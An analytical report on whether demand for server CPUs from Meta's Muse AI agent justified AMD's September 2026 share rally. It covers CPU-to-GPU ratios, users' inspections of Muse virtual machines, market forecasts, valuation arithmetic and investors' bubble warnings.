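Analysts often start with the CPU-to-GPU ratio, the number of CPUs a data centre installs for each GPU, rather than calculating CPU demand from individual tasks. Citi put the ratio at 1:8 for training AI models and 1:4 for running them, and expected it to reach 1:1 or more for agents. 龙 reports these ratios without stating whether they count chips or cores.

FactSet's ratios are nearly the same as Citi's, but its 1:8 and 1:4 cover only host nodes, the CPUs inside a GPU system that feed the GPUs. FactSet thinks this ratio could eventually reach between 1:2 and 1:1. It counts the servers that run agents' tools separately. If Citi's 1:1 includes those servers, the two forecasts agree less than they appear to, because FactSet's ratio would have to include them too for a fair comparison.

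Analysts can correctly give very different CPU-to-GPU ratios for the same AI system, depending on whether they count CPU cores or chips. *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (Burke, 2026) reports that Helios, AMD's new AI system, has 72 GPUs. AMD's slides from the July launch event list 4,600 CPU cores, or about 64 for every GPU. If the system uses AMD's 256-core processors, it has 18 of them, or one chip for every four GPUs.

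The hardware news site Wccftech has reported much higher estimates, from 4 to 40 CPUs per GPU. If these figures refer to cores, Helios already exceeds the top of the range. If they refer to chips, operators would need many more processors. AMD's slides show a rack with 192 chips of 256 cores each, or 49,152 cores in total. An operator would have to add about 1.4 of these racks to each Helios to reach four chips per GPU, and about 15 to reach forty. Even at $3,000 a chip, the low end of what FactSet says Arm expects for new AI CPUs, forty chips would cost $120,000 per GPU, while Citi's figures imply only about $35,000 to $49,000 for the GPU itself. The upper estimate may suit some unusual workload, but it's hard to believe as an industry average.

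Measurements of real agents are more useful here than ratios from forecasts. In *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (2025), Ritik Raj, Hong Wang and Tushar Krishna profiled five agent workloads, including a coding agent and a chemistry agent. Tools running on CPUs took up to 90.6% of the time to complete a request. When the system handled many requests together, CPUs accounted for up to 44% of the energy the processors used for the work. Both figures are maximums, and none of the five workloads was a personal agent like Muse.

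The number of CPUs a data centre needs per GPU also depends on how many requests each GPU handles at once, so a task that spends 90% of its time on CPUs doesn't necessarily require nine CPUs per GPU. A task might use one CPU core for 90 seconds and a GPU for ten. If the GPU handles one request at a time, nine cores are enough to keep it busy, and a 256-core chip could serve 28 GPUs. But operators usually have a GPU work on many requests at once. With 50 at a time, the GPU would need 450 cores, or nearly two whole chips, for the same task.

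In October, Arm published its own tests of agent workloads. Uko (2026), in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*, reported that the chip outperformed AMD's EPYC 9755 by an average of 20% across seven workloads and delivered nearly twice the performance per rack, though Arm modelled the rack figure. Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI helped develop the method. AMD had claimed in July slides that its newer Venice chips could run up to 2.8 times as many agents per watt as Arm-based ones. These comparisons help buyers choose between CPUs and could affect each supplier's market share, but they don't measure how many CPUs an agent needs for each GPU.

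### What Citi's GPU model implies for CPUs

Citi's October report models in detail how many GPUs Muse might need, and its figures can also be used to test the 1:1 ratio. In its base case, the typical user makes four simple requests and assigns 12 agent tasks a day. Each request takes one model call and each task takes eight, for a total of 100 calls a day. Citi estimated that this user needs 0.002 of a GPU from Nvidia's GB200 generation, so one GPU can serve about 500 such users. A user who only chats would need between an eighth and a quarter as much GPU capacity.

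Citi expected Muse to need between 200,000 and 390,000 GPUs at 100 million daily users, which would bring Nvidia $7 billion to $19 billion in one-off revenue. At one CPU chip per GPU, the lower figure would require 200,000 CPUs, or about $2.7 billion of sales at the flagship list price. With 128 cores per chip and 30% utilisation, as assumed earlier, these chips could give each agent task about nine minutes of CPU time. That seems generous for a task like sending a dinner invitation, but not for one that involves writing and running software.

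If AMD sold all 200,000 chips and kept 40% of the revenue as profit, again an illustrative figure, it would earn about $1.1 billion. This would be a one-time profit until Meta needed to replace the chips. Analysts already expected AMD to earn roughly $24 billion over the following year, and its market value rose by $91 billion on 21 September alone. Muse with 100 million users would therefore justify only a small part of that rise. Justifying the rest would require a much larger audience, many more CPUs per user, or similar agents from other companies. Investors who bought on the Muse news were probably counting on some mixture of these and treating Muse as early evidence that ordinary people wanted agents.

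UncoverAlpha had published a scenario on 9 September that used the same number of people but counted monthly users. It estimated that running the model would cost Meta between $2.6 billion and $10 billion a year if each user consumed five to ten million tokens a week. The estimate leaves out the CPUs, memory and storage for the virtual machines, the costs that matter most to the investment case for AMD, Intel and Arm.

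### Forecasts of the server-CPU market in 2030

AMD raised its forecast for server CPU sales by all suppliers in 2030 from about $60 billion to $120 billion, and then in July 2026 to more than $200 billion. Bank of America forecast $170 billion. Citi's forecast of $300 billion came two weeks after the rally, so it cannot have influenced buyers on 21 September.

| Source | Sales in 2025 | Sales in 2030 | Implied growth per year |
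|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, July 2026 | About $26 billion | About $220 billion | 53% |
| FactSet, August 2026 | $30–35 billion | More than $200 billion | At least 42–46% |
| Citi, October 2026 | $29 billion | $300 billion | 60% |

The sources' figures differ for 2025 as well as 2030, which suggests that they don't all count the same products. Some CPUs are sold on the open market, Nvidia sells others only as part of GPU systems, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google design their own for use in their data centres. FactSet says the cloud companies' own chips could limit other suppliers' sales. Arm would benefit from a larger market even where cloud companies choose their own chips, because those chips use its technology, but AMD and Intel would lose those sales.

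FactSet attributes the forecast to company announcements and calls the $200 billion opportunity "claimed", so its figure should not count as independent support for AMD's. FactSet does show what has to happen for the claim to come true. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected servers dedicated to agents to make up more than half of the 2030 market, but described them as still at an early stage. AMD also aimed for more than half of all server-CPU revenue, or about $110 billion a year, which is more than six times its estimated CPU revenue for 2026.

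Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, was more persuaded. He argued that AMD's forecast deserved more weight than a typical product-launch claim because it drew on close work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy the computing power. AMD reasoned that every step an agent takes needs CPUs to coordinate the work around the GPUs. Large customers know their own plans better than outside analysts do, but they can change those plans. Burke also thought AMD had only outlined how agents would divide work between CPUs and GPUs. Futurum does paid work for many of the technology companies it covers.

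Citi's forecast of a $300 billion server CPU market in 2030 depends on rapid growth in both CPUs dedicated to agents and other server CPUs. Citi expects sales of agent CPUs to grow by 247% a year and reach 52% of the market in 2030. That would be about $156 billion, up from roughly $0.3 billion in 2025 if the growth rate covers all five years. Sales of other server CPUs would have to grow fivefold, or about 38% a year, to supply the remaining $144 billion. FactSet describes the historical growth of general-purpose servers as high single digits. CPUs in GPU systems and higher prices could make up some of the difference. Based on the report, Citi raised its price target for AMD to $800, 30% above the close on 21 September.

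### The shortage of server CPUs

Buyers were already struggling to get enough server CPUs in 2026. Intel said in July that data-centre customers wanted more than it could produce. It expected industry-wide shortages of silicon wafers, memory and substrates (the boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer) to continue. It forecast strong double-digit growth in server sales for both 2026 and 2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company could meet half of the CPU demand from companies that build the most advanced AI models.

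Tan's statement supports the view that AI companies wanted more CPUs, but it is hard to estimate sales from it. The half that Intel could not supply might have been firm orders or tentative requests that customers would drop if prices rose. Customers may also have asked more than one supplier for the same processors. During a shortage, a company that needs 10,000 processors might request 10,000 from both Intel and AMD, expecting neither to deliver in full. The two suppliers would then report combined demand for 20,000, but the company would cancel one request once the other was filled.

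Suppliers benefit from talking about shortages, because customers who fear missing out accept higher prices and longer contracts, and shareholders more readily approve of spending on factories. Intel planned to spend more than $20 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, up from an earlier $18 billion. Tan's statement could still be true. The 48% rise in Intel's average selling price is consistent with it, although much of that rise came from customers choosing bigger chips.

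A shortage also limits how quickly new demand can become revenue. If AMD and Intel were already selling everything they could make, an extra order from Meta would mostly raise prices or displace another customer until the two companies could increase production. By then they would face more competition. FactSet expected Nvidia, Arm and Qualcomm to join them in selling server CPUs on the open market by the end of 2028, and expected the first new supply to ease the shortage from late 2026.

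## What was known about Muse's actual processor use

On 22 September, the day after the rally, the AI news site Implicator pointed out that neither Meta's launch material nor the day's reporting gave the amount of CPU capacity Muse used or named the maker of its processors. Analysts' published CPU-to-GPU ratios were not based on measured Muse workloads either. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) had reported on launch day that each agent ran on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. By 25 September, some users had inspected their virtual machines and reported their size.

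### What users found inside their machines

Muse can run commands on its virtual machine, so users can ask it to inspect that machine. Rohan Adwankar did this and described the results in a blog post, which XenoSpectrum compared with Meta's technical account. The Linux command `nproc`, which counts the processors available to a program, returned 2. Adwankar also found 7.7 GiB of memory, no GPU, and about 100 GB of storage that survived when Meta replaced the machine during an update. A second user, Cygankiewicz, stress-tested Muse until the software that manages its agents began to time out, and found the same processor count and amount of memory.

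The two processors are vCPUs, virtual processors that Meta's software assigns to the virtual machine. They run on the processor of the host, the physical server. Roach, writing for Tom's Hardware, identified that processor as an AMD EPYC 9D25 from the Turin generation, with 128 cores and 256 threads. Each core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Software inside a virtual machine can usually read the name of the host's processor, although the operator can hide or change it.

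The published findings cover very few machines. Adwankar and Cygankiewicz each reported on one user's machine, and the only others are those Roach's report relied on. Two matching results are fairly good evidence of the usual machine size, since Meta would have little reason to give similar users machines of different sizes. They are weaker evidence of who supplies the chips. If a quarter of Muse's machines ran on another company's chips and the rest on AMD's, two machines picked at random would still both run on AMD chips 56% of the time.

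Meta has not published a guaranteed machine size, the performance users can expect at busy times, or whether paying customers get larger machines. Some later news stories still described two vCPUs, 8 GB and 100 GB as what Meta promises everyone. The inspections partly answered Implicator's question about whose processors ran Muse. They gave only an upper limit on the CPU capacity each user's own machine could use, because two vCPUs may sit idle nearly all day.

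### How many people were using Muse

Outside estimates of Muse's early audience were similar. ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026) gave an estimate of 642,000 daily US phone users within 12 days of launch. The analytics firm Similarweb put daily users at about 700,000, ten times the number 11 days earlier, according to 财联社's *爆火的Meta Muse，出现算力不足导致的故障* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 25 September. Meta was offering Muse only in the United States and Canada.

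Weekly figures are higher because they include people who use Muse only once or twice a week. Internal Meta data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published around the start of October, showed that more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way.

Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts. About 25% of them used Muse on any given day, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), which implies about 2.5 million users a day. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reported that a quarter of account holders used Muse every day.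 This is a stronger claim, because 25% could be active on any given day even if far fewer used it every day.

### An estimate without sharing

The simplest way to estimate Muse's processor needs is to give each daily user two vCPUs that nobody else can use. If a vCPU takes one thread, a 256-thread processor can serve 128 users:

processors = daily users × 2 ÷ 256

For 700,000 users, that is 1.4 million vCPUs, or about 5,500 processors. For the audience of 100 million in Citi's October report, it is 200 million vCPUs, or about 780,000 processors. The table also gives the result if each vCPU takes a full core, which halves the number of users per processor.

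| Daily users | vCPUs | Processors, one thread per vCPU | Processors, one core per vCPU | Cost, one thread per vCPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (late September) | 1.4 million | 5,500 | 11,000 | $74 million |
| 2.5 million (implied on 21 October) | 5 million | 19,500 | 39,000 | $264 million |
| 100 million (Citi's example) | 200 million | 780,000 | 1.56 million | $10.5 billion |

These are all estimates, and they cover only the users' own virtual machines. The cost estimates assume a price of $13,500 per processor, the middle of FactSet's list-price range for flagship server CPUs. No public price for the 9D25 is known, and a customer as large as Meta almost certainly pays less than list price.

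Press reports gave a figure twice as high for 100 million users. 财联社 cited an industry calculation that Meta would need 200 million CPU cores, or about 1.58 million AMD processors with 126 cores each. The calculation counted every vCPU as a core, although a vCPU on this kind of processor is usually a thread. It also used 126 cores per processor where Roach reported 128, perhaps because of a typing error or an allowance for the host's own software, but the difference hardly affects the result.

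Counting cores could still be right. Two customers' programs running on the same core can sometimes leak information to each other, so some operators switch off the second thread on each core. The published specification of 256 threads doesn't show whether Meta uses them all. But Meta could also prevent this by giving both threads of a core to one user, and a machine with two vCPUs would use exactly one core that way. Two threads on one core also do less work than two separate cores because they share circuits.

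Newer chips would reduce the number of processors needed. AMD's EPYC 9006 processors, which it advertises for running agents, have up to 256 cores and 512 threads. About 390,000 of the 256-core version could serve 100 million users, though AMD's sales would not necessarily halve, because bigger chips usually cost more. *AMD puts 32,768 CPU cores in a rack built for AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes a rack called Helion, which at two threads per core has room for 32,768 machines of the size Adwankar found. Late September's 700,000 users would fit in 22 racks, and 100 million would need about 3,050.

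### What the processors would be worth to AMD

Processors for 700,000 users would cost $74 million, less than a thousandth of the $91 billion that AMD gained in market value on 21 September. Processors for 100 million users would cost $10.5 billion, still only 12% of that gain.

However, this comparison is too harsh on the investors, because market value reflects many years of expected profit and the $10.5 billion is a single round of purchases. If Meta kept 780,000 AMD processors in service and replaced each one after five years, it would buy about 156,000 a year for $2.1 billion. AMD would earn about $840 million a year from those sales at the 40% profit margin assumed earlier. AMD's shares traded at about 41 times expected annual profit, so investors might value that income at $35 billion, or 38% of the one-day gain.

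That valuation is generous, because investors pay 41 times a company's profit when they expect the profit to grow, and replacement orders from a fleet of constant size would not grow. The calculation also assumes an audience 140 times that of late September, no sharing between users, and AMD as the only supplier. With 700,000 users, the same method gives about $240 million.

Meta may not have needed to buy new processors for Muse's first users. According to AMD, Meta already had millions of EPYC CPUs, including Turin chips. If "millions" means at least two million, 5,500 processors would be less than 0.3% of them. Meta may have made room by moving older work aside. AMD had been selling Turin processors since 2024, so the discovery that Muse ran on them confirmed that AMD was a supplier but was not evidence of a new order.

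Cloud rental prices show why Meta is unlikely to reserve a machine for every user around the clock. vmprices' *64 vCPU 256 GB VM price* (2026) lists prices for a virtual machine with the vCPUs and memory of 32 Muse machines. On 1 December, Amazon and Google each charged $1,800 a month for it in the United States, or about $56 per Muse-sized machine. In their cheapest regions, Amazon charged $1,183 and Google $1,304, or about $37 and $41 per Muse-sized machine. Meta's costs should be lower, since those prices include the cloud companies' profits. But most Muse users pay nothing, and the cheaper paid plan costs $20 a month.

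### How many CPUs per GPU

Citi's estimate of 200,000 to 390,000 GPUs for 100 million users allows a rough check on the published ratios. With 780,000 CPUs, Meta would have two to four CPUs per GPU. If each vCPU took a full core, the ratio would be four to eight CPUs per GPU.

These results overlap only with the bottom of Wccftech's reported range of 4 to 40 CPUs per GPU. To reach 40 with Citi's lower GPU figure, Meta would need 8 million CPUs, enough to give every user about 20 vCPUs, whereas Adwankar and Cygankiewicz each found two. If cores are counted instead of CPUs, the estimate is roughly 250 to 500 per GPU, far above the range.

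The estimate of two to four CPUs per GPU is probably too high, because it reserves two vCPUs for each person all day, while Citi's lower figure has about 500 people sharing each GPU. If 500 people also shared each CPU, the ratio would be one to one. Each CPU would then run 1,000 vCPUs on 256 threads, or about four per thread, which is modest for machines that are idle most of the time.

### Sharing, idle machines and memory

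XenoSpectrum warns against estimating Meta's needs by multiplying two vCPUs by the number of users. At any given moment, many users' machines are not running, and Meta doesn't have to reserve a physical thread for each vCPU. In the illustration used earlier, a person gives Muse 12 tasks a day, and each task uses one core for a minute. That person needs a core for 12 minutes a day, which is less than 1% of the time.

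If a fifth of the 100 million users' machines are running at the busiest moment and Meta assigns four vCPUs to each thread, the requirement falls by a factor of 20, from 780,000 processors to about 39,000. Both assumptions are invented, but neither is extreme. Meta has not published the real values.

The number of daily users could also understate the number of machines at work. 龙 reported in *扎克伯格谈Muse* that Zuckerberg said in an interview that agents regularly wake themselves, check their users' goals and continue unfinished jobs. Someone who has not opened the app for a week may therefore still use some CPU time. If all 10 million machines woke for one minute every hour, about 167,000 would be running at any moment on average. Without sharing, they would need about 1,300 processors. They would need many more if the agents did substantial work each time they woke.

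Memory may limit sharing before processing power does. With 128 machines on a processor and 8 GiB for each, the server needs 1,024 GiB of memory per processor. If four vCPUs shared each thread, it would need four times as much when every machine used its full allowance. Adwankar found that his machine could return unused memory to the host, which could then reassign it to another user. The amount of physical memory needed therefore depends on how much users' programs hold in memory.

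Zuckerberg has promised a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, that will prevent even Meta from reading a user's content. Systems of this kind usually encrypt a virtual machine's memory, which can make that memory harder for the host to reclaim and share. If many users chose it, Meta might have to run fewer virtual machines on each server.

### Browsers and model servers

Muse uses more processors than the two vCPUs in a user's main machine. Meta runs the browser separately, and Adwankar's machine connected to another virtual machine when it needed a browser. Loading web pages takes a lot of CPU work, so the browser machines could add substantially to the total. If each one also had two vCPUs and ran for half as long as the user's main machine, it would add about 50% to the average CPU requirement. No measurement of the browser machines' size is available. Users' files also need storage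 servers, which have their own CPUs and must keep the data when a user's machine is off.

The servers that run the Muse Spark model also use CPUs. The Nvidia GB200 systems on which Citi based its estimate have one CPU for every two GPUs, so Citi's range implies 100,000 to 195,000 CPUs in the model servers, compared with 39,000 processors for users' machines in the sharing example. Nvidia makes the model servers' CPUs with Arm's technology, so they would earn royalties for Arm but bring no CPU sales to AMD or Intel. By the end of October, Yu (2026) was reporting in *Nvidia moves beyond GPUs as Meta's Muse agent stack pulls it deeper* that Muse was drawing Nvidia into more of the infrastructure around its GPUs. Investors could therefore have correctly expected Muse to increase total CPU demand but misjudged which companies would supply the CPUs.

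### Failures and heavy use

Muse had problems in its first weeks that looked like signs of a processor shortage. One was the tenfold gap between early users' consumption and the testers', which Wang had disclosed on 9 September. SaaSHub, an independent site that tracks whether online services are working, later listed Muse as "degraded". People could still reach it, but some reported problems, most often that it could not search. In a test, an AI researcher asked Muse to create 120 sub-agents at once, and 87 of the attempts failed.

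财联社's headline attributed Muse's faults to insufficient computing power. 李 described the same problems in *还没破百万日活，Meta Muse就频频掉链子* but cautioned that they did not directly prove a shortage of computing power. Even if there was a shortage, it could have been of GPUs.

Wang's comparison is probably about tokens, which mainly measure GPU work. A Gizmodo reporter had Muse build an imitation of an old Macintosh desktop with a working Paint program, and Muse then reported that about 11% of the free weekly allowance had been used. At 100 million tokens a week, that is about 11 million. This number doesn't show how long the CPU worked, because the model can produce thousands of words of code that a CPU runs in a fraction of a second.

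Meta's response to the heavy use is also unclear. 李 reported that it changed its token policy and raised users' allowances, but the wording in 财联社's report could mean that it imposed tighter limits. A company that had run out of capacity would be more likely to cut allowances, although it might raise them to keep new users happy.

The sub-agents may have failed for several reasons. The researcher's own machine may have run out of memory, since 7.7 GiB split among 120 sub-agents leaves about 65 MB for each, compared with about 240 MB each for 33. Meta may cap the number of sub-agents per user to control costs, or the software that starts them may not handle so many requests at once. Any of these could happen while most of Meta's servers were idle. One person's test also can't show how Muse performed for other users, few of whom need 120 sub-agents.

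Search failures are even harder to trace. A website may block the agent, a search service may limit requests, or Meta's safety software may stop the request, and SaaSHub's label doesn't distinguish between these causes. Measurements of how long Muse's machines waited for a physical processor would be better evidence of a CPU shortage, especially if the waits grew at busy hours and shrank when Meta added servers. Linux can record part of this delay as "steal time", the time when a virtual machine is ready to work but the host is running something else. No published steal-time measurements for Muse have been found.

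### What Meta disclosed in October

Meta's October results included better user numbers but still no figure for CPUs. Zuckerberg told analysts, according to 东方财富网's translation, that Muse needed a lot of computing power in the near term. He expected Meta to use that power more than ten times as efficiently within a year, and said the company was building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years.

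Meta spent $34.9 billion on servers, data centres, networks and other capital projects in the third quarter. Without sharing, processors for 2.5 million daily users would have cost less than 1% of that. A billion daily users would need 7.8 million processors without sharing, which would cost about $105 billion at list price, roughly three-quarters of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Meta could spread the purchases over several years, but the $105 billion excludes memory, storage and GPUs. Sharing would save so much at that scale that Meta would almost certainly do it.

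Zuckerberg did not say how the expected tenfold improvement would split between CPUs and GPUs. He said Meta was developing smaller, more efficient models that could match the intelligence of Muse Wonder, its most capable model. Such models would mainly save GPU time. If Meta needed a tenth as many GPUs but the same number of CPUs to serve the same users, the no-sharing estimate of two to four CPUs per GPU would rise to between 20 and 40, reaching the top of Wccftech's range without Meta buying more CPUs.

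## Who warned of exuberance, on what grounds, and how optimists replied

Few warnings around 21 September 2026 were about the rally itself. Articles on AMD mostly expressed doubts as questions, such as whether the shares had peaked. The Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and professional fund managers gave more detailed warnings about AI shares in general.

### Warnings about AMD and about AI shares in general

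On Friday 18 September, the last trading day before the rally, the German article *AMD-Aktie* (2026) asked whether AMD's growth justified its high valuation. On Monday 21 September, *AMD-Aktie schießt auf neues Allzeithoch, doch das mahnt jetzt zur Vorsicht!* (2026) described AMD's rise past its earlier peak as a chart breakout, but also saw reason for concern. Insider Monkey's *AMD Just Joined the Trillion-Dollar Club* asked on 24 September whether this was the top.

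Insider Monkey's *AMD’s $1 Trillion Valuation Raises the Bar for its AI Ambitions* (27 September) made the most definite claim about AMD. Citing Reuters, it said that AMD's latest quarterly revenue had fallen slightly short of investors' hopes, so its $1 trillion value owed more to expected growth than to recent results.

Such headlines tend to follow the share price. On 15 September, with AMD at $493.41, *AMD-Aktie vor neuem Rekordhoch* (2026) asked whether a correction was coming. Two weeks later, with the shares more than $100 higher, a second article, *AMD-Aktie* (2026), asked whether they could double.

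Asked whether an AI bubble could burst, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the BBC on 1 October, "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). On 13 October, the IMF named a fall in AI-related shares as one of three main risks to financial markets, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Neither Bailey nor the IMF singled out CPU makers or gave a date for a fall.

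Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. Its September survey ran from the 4th to the 10th, so some managers answered before Muse's launch on the 8th. Its October survey ran from the 2nd to the 8th, after the rally. The surveys show what professional investors feared and what they bought.

### Price charts and the relative strength index

Many chart analysts use the relative strength index (RSI) to judge whether a share has risen too fast. It compares the share's average daily gain with its average daily loss over a recent period, usually 14 trading days:

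RSI = 100 − 100 ÷ (1 + average gain ÷ average loss)

Both averages cover all 14 days, so a day when the price fell counts as a gain of zero. Equal gains and losses produce an RSI of 50. Analysts usually call a share "overbought" above 70 and "oversold" below 30.

AMD's RSI on 21 September was probably high, though no published figure has been found. The shares gained about $123 in the five trading days to that Monday's close. If they rose on all five days, and their gains and losses over the previous nine days came to $50 each, the 14-day totals would be $173 of gains and $50 of losses. That ratio of 3.46 would give an RSI of about 78.

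A high RSI is weak evidence of exuberance, because the formula doesn't include a company's profits. It also doesn't measure the size of a rise very well. A share that gains one cent a day for 14 days has no losses, so its RSI is 100, the maximum. In a long climb, the RSI can stay above 70, the "overbought" level, for weeks. AMD rose from about $200 in March to more than $500 by June, and a trader who sold at the first overbought reading would probably have missed much of that gain.

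Another chart measure is the gap between a price and its average over the last 200 trading days. *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was 69% above that average in early June, which the investment podcast it describes called unprecedented in 25 years. Chip shares had roughly doubled in a year, but a price that doubles at a steady pace ends the year only about 30% above its 200-day average. The 69% gap therefore reflects how much of the rise had come in the last few months.

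AMD also closed far above its 200-day average on Monday 21 September. Its shares had traded a little above $200 over the winter, climbed through April and May, and then moved between $450 and $550 over the summer, according to *Advanced Micro Devices (AMD)* (2026). Those prices imply a 200-day average of about $355, which Monday's close exceeded by more than 70%. Single companies' shares swing more than an index, so the same gap is less unusual for AMD than it was for the chip index.

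*Advanced Micro Devices (AMD)* also named $526 as the price level that would determine the next $100 move. The shares closed almost $90 above that level on 21 September, two trading days after the article appeared. Such levels can help a trader decide when to buy or sell, but they have no bearing on whether AMD is worth $1 trillion.

### Valuation

AMD's shares cost about 41 times expected profit in September, against about 19 for the S&P 500. We found no comparable ratios for Intel or Arm from the week of the rally. To trade at 19 times profit, Intel, valued at $645 billion, would need to earn about $34 billion a year, and Arm, valued at $342 billion, about $18 billion. AMD would need to earn $53 billion, more than twice the roughly $24 billion that analysts expected.

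A high price-to-profit ratio is reasonable if profits grow fast enough. Suppose an investor buys AMD at $615.52 and wants a 10% annual return for five years, all from the share price. The price must then reach $615.52 × 1.1⁵, or about $991. If investors are by then willing to pay only 19 times expected profit, that profit must be $991 ÷ 19, or about $52 a share. It was about $15 in September, so it must grow 3.5-fold, or 28% a year. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios.

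| Ratio of price to expected profit after five years | Profit per share needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (the S&P 500 in September 2026) | $52 | 28% |
| 30 | $33 | 17% |
| 41 (unchanged) | $24 | 10% |
| 44 (AMD's ten-year average) | $23 | 8% |

Whether AMD looks expensive therefore depends heavily on the multiple of earnings investors will pay for it in 2031. If the multiple holds, 10% growth is enough, which is modest for a company whose customers cannot get all the processors they want. If it falls to the market's level, AMD has to earn about $85 billion a year. If AMD meets its aim of about $110 billion a year in server-CPU revenue and keeps 40% as profit, the illustrative margin used earlier, it would earn $44 billion from those chips. GPUs and other products would have to earn the remaining $41 billion or so.

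AMD's own average ratio is a lenient standard, because it covers ten years in which investors mostly expected fast growth from a much smaller company. Doubling a $24 billion profit is harder than doubling a $2 billion one. But the S&P 500's ratio is too strict for a company still growing much faster than most of the index's members.

Bailey raised a different problem with valuations when he said that everybody was "currently priced to be a winner". He gave the example of Netscape, which he remembered as the first leader in internet search and which no longer exists. Netscape was known for its web browser, but it is still an example of an early leader in a growing industry that disappeared.

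His point applies well to 21 September, when three companies that compete for server-CPU sales gained $211 billion between them. They can all do well if the market grows as much as AMD predicts. Intel's share could fall to a fifth of a $220 billion market, and it would still sell $44 billion of server CPUs a year, more than all suppliers combined sold in 2025. If sales reached only the $60 billion that AMD had earlier forecast for 2030, a one-fifth share would be $12 billion, and the companies could grow only modestly without taking sales from one another.

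### Narrow breadth

Market breadth is how widely a rise in an index is shared among its companies. The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so a few very large ones can lift it while most of the others fall. Analysts measure breadth, for example, by counting how many companies rose or by comparing the index with a version that weights every company equally.

Breadth was narrow on 21 September, when more companies in the S&P 500 hit new lows than new highs. If the index's companies were worth about $65 trillion, the day's 1.49% rise added about $950 billion. AMD and Intel, two of roughly 500 companies in the index, accounted for $161 billion of that, about a sixth. Arm is not in the index.

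The pattern had begun before the rally. Daily Chartbook's *A good chunk of the stock market is trading like a bet* (2026), a collection of market charts from 11 September, took its title from a remark that many shares were behaving like a bet against chipmakers. Investors may have been selling other shares to buy chip shares, then reversing the trade.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cramer's concentrated bet* (2026) went further and called breadth the narrowest since the collapse of the dot-com boom. It didn't name a measure, so nobody can check the comparison. The count of highs and lows is consistent with a narrow market, but one day's count isn't enough to rank September 2026 against the past 25 years.

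Even a well-measured lack of breadth is better evidence about the whole market than about AMD. It means index fund owners depend more than they may realise on a few chip and technology companies. It doesn't show that those companies are overpriced, because profits can be concentrated too. In the spring, analysts had expected chipmakers' earnings to grow rapidly, which would explain some of the gap between chip shares and the rest.

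### Crowded trades and borrowed money

Fund managers call a trade crowded when they think too many investors hold the same position. If those investors all try to sell at once, there are few buyers left, and the price can fall sharply on fairly minor news. Bank of America asks managers to name the most crowded trade. It also reports the net overweight in technology, which is the percentage of managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark minus the percentage holding fewer.

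卜, in *高处不胜寒？*, and 卜, in *美银基金经理调查*, reported the June and September surveys for Wallstreetcn. The October results come from 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026).

| Survey | Managers naming chip shares as the most crowded trade | Net overweight in technology | Cash as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 80% | 26% | 4.1% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 30% | 3.9% |
| October 2026 | Still the top answer | 37% | |

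The June figure for crowding was the highest in the survey's history. By September, managers were less worried about crowding in chip shares. After the rally they bought more technology shares, and their overweight in October was the largest since August 2020. A manager can believe that a trade is crowded and still join it, because a fund that stays out of a rising market risks losing clients to funds that bought in.

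The October survey also found that 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, a difference of about five people among the 161 who answered. The answers are also hard to read as a warning, because someone who expects a bubble next year may think prices have another year to rise, which is a reason to buy now and sell later.

Bank of America derives its own signals from the surveys. It treats very low cash holdings as a reason to sell, because managers with little cash can't buy many more shares. Its cash rule and a separate gauge of bullishness both indicated "sell" in September, and the gauge had already done so in August. AMD then rose to a record. The signals didn't help in timing this rally, but one rally doesn't refute them, because they concern global markets over a longer period.

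Borrowing can make a correction worse. The Bank of England reported that companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early September, more than double the total for 2025. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) set out the IMF's concern about circular financing, in which one AI company funds another that has promised to buy its products. They examined 14 such deals since 2023, in which companies committed to $1.4 trillion of future purchases in return for $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt financing.

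If one of the buyers runs into financial trouble, its supplier loses both expected sales and money on its investment. The supplier's past growth will then have overstated how much customers could afford without its help. This is a good reason for caution about profit forecasts for companies that sell to AI laboratories. It applies less directly to Muse, because Meta is profitable and is buying servers for its own product, although large cloud companies were also borrowing more.

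### Unproven demand

Implicator made the criticism most specific to the rally when it pointed out that nobody had published Muse's processor use. Investors were therefore guessing at the size of Meta's orders. Those orders could still have been large, and server CPUs were in short supply regardless of Muse's needs.

Fund managers had similar doubts about AI as a whole. In September, 80% of those in Bank of America's Asian survey wanted clearer evidence that AI was earning money before they would buy more AI-related shares. In the global survey, the share of managers who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by 33 percentage points, matching the record. But 79% expected no large cloud company to announce a cut in AI spending during 2026. These answers are consistent, because a chipmaker can sell everything it makes for another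 year even if its customers later regret what they bought.

### The optimists' case

Jim Cramer, host of the American investment programme *Mad Money*, made the case for CPU makers on 28 September. According to 24/7 Wall St., he argued that Muse was starting a cycle of CPU demand that higher interest rates could not stop, and that Intel, AMD and Arm would benefit. Intel's shares had fallen that day after a steep climb, and Cramer treated the drop as another chance to buy.

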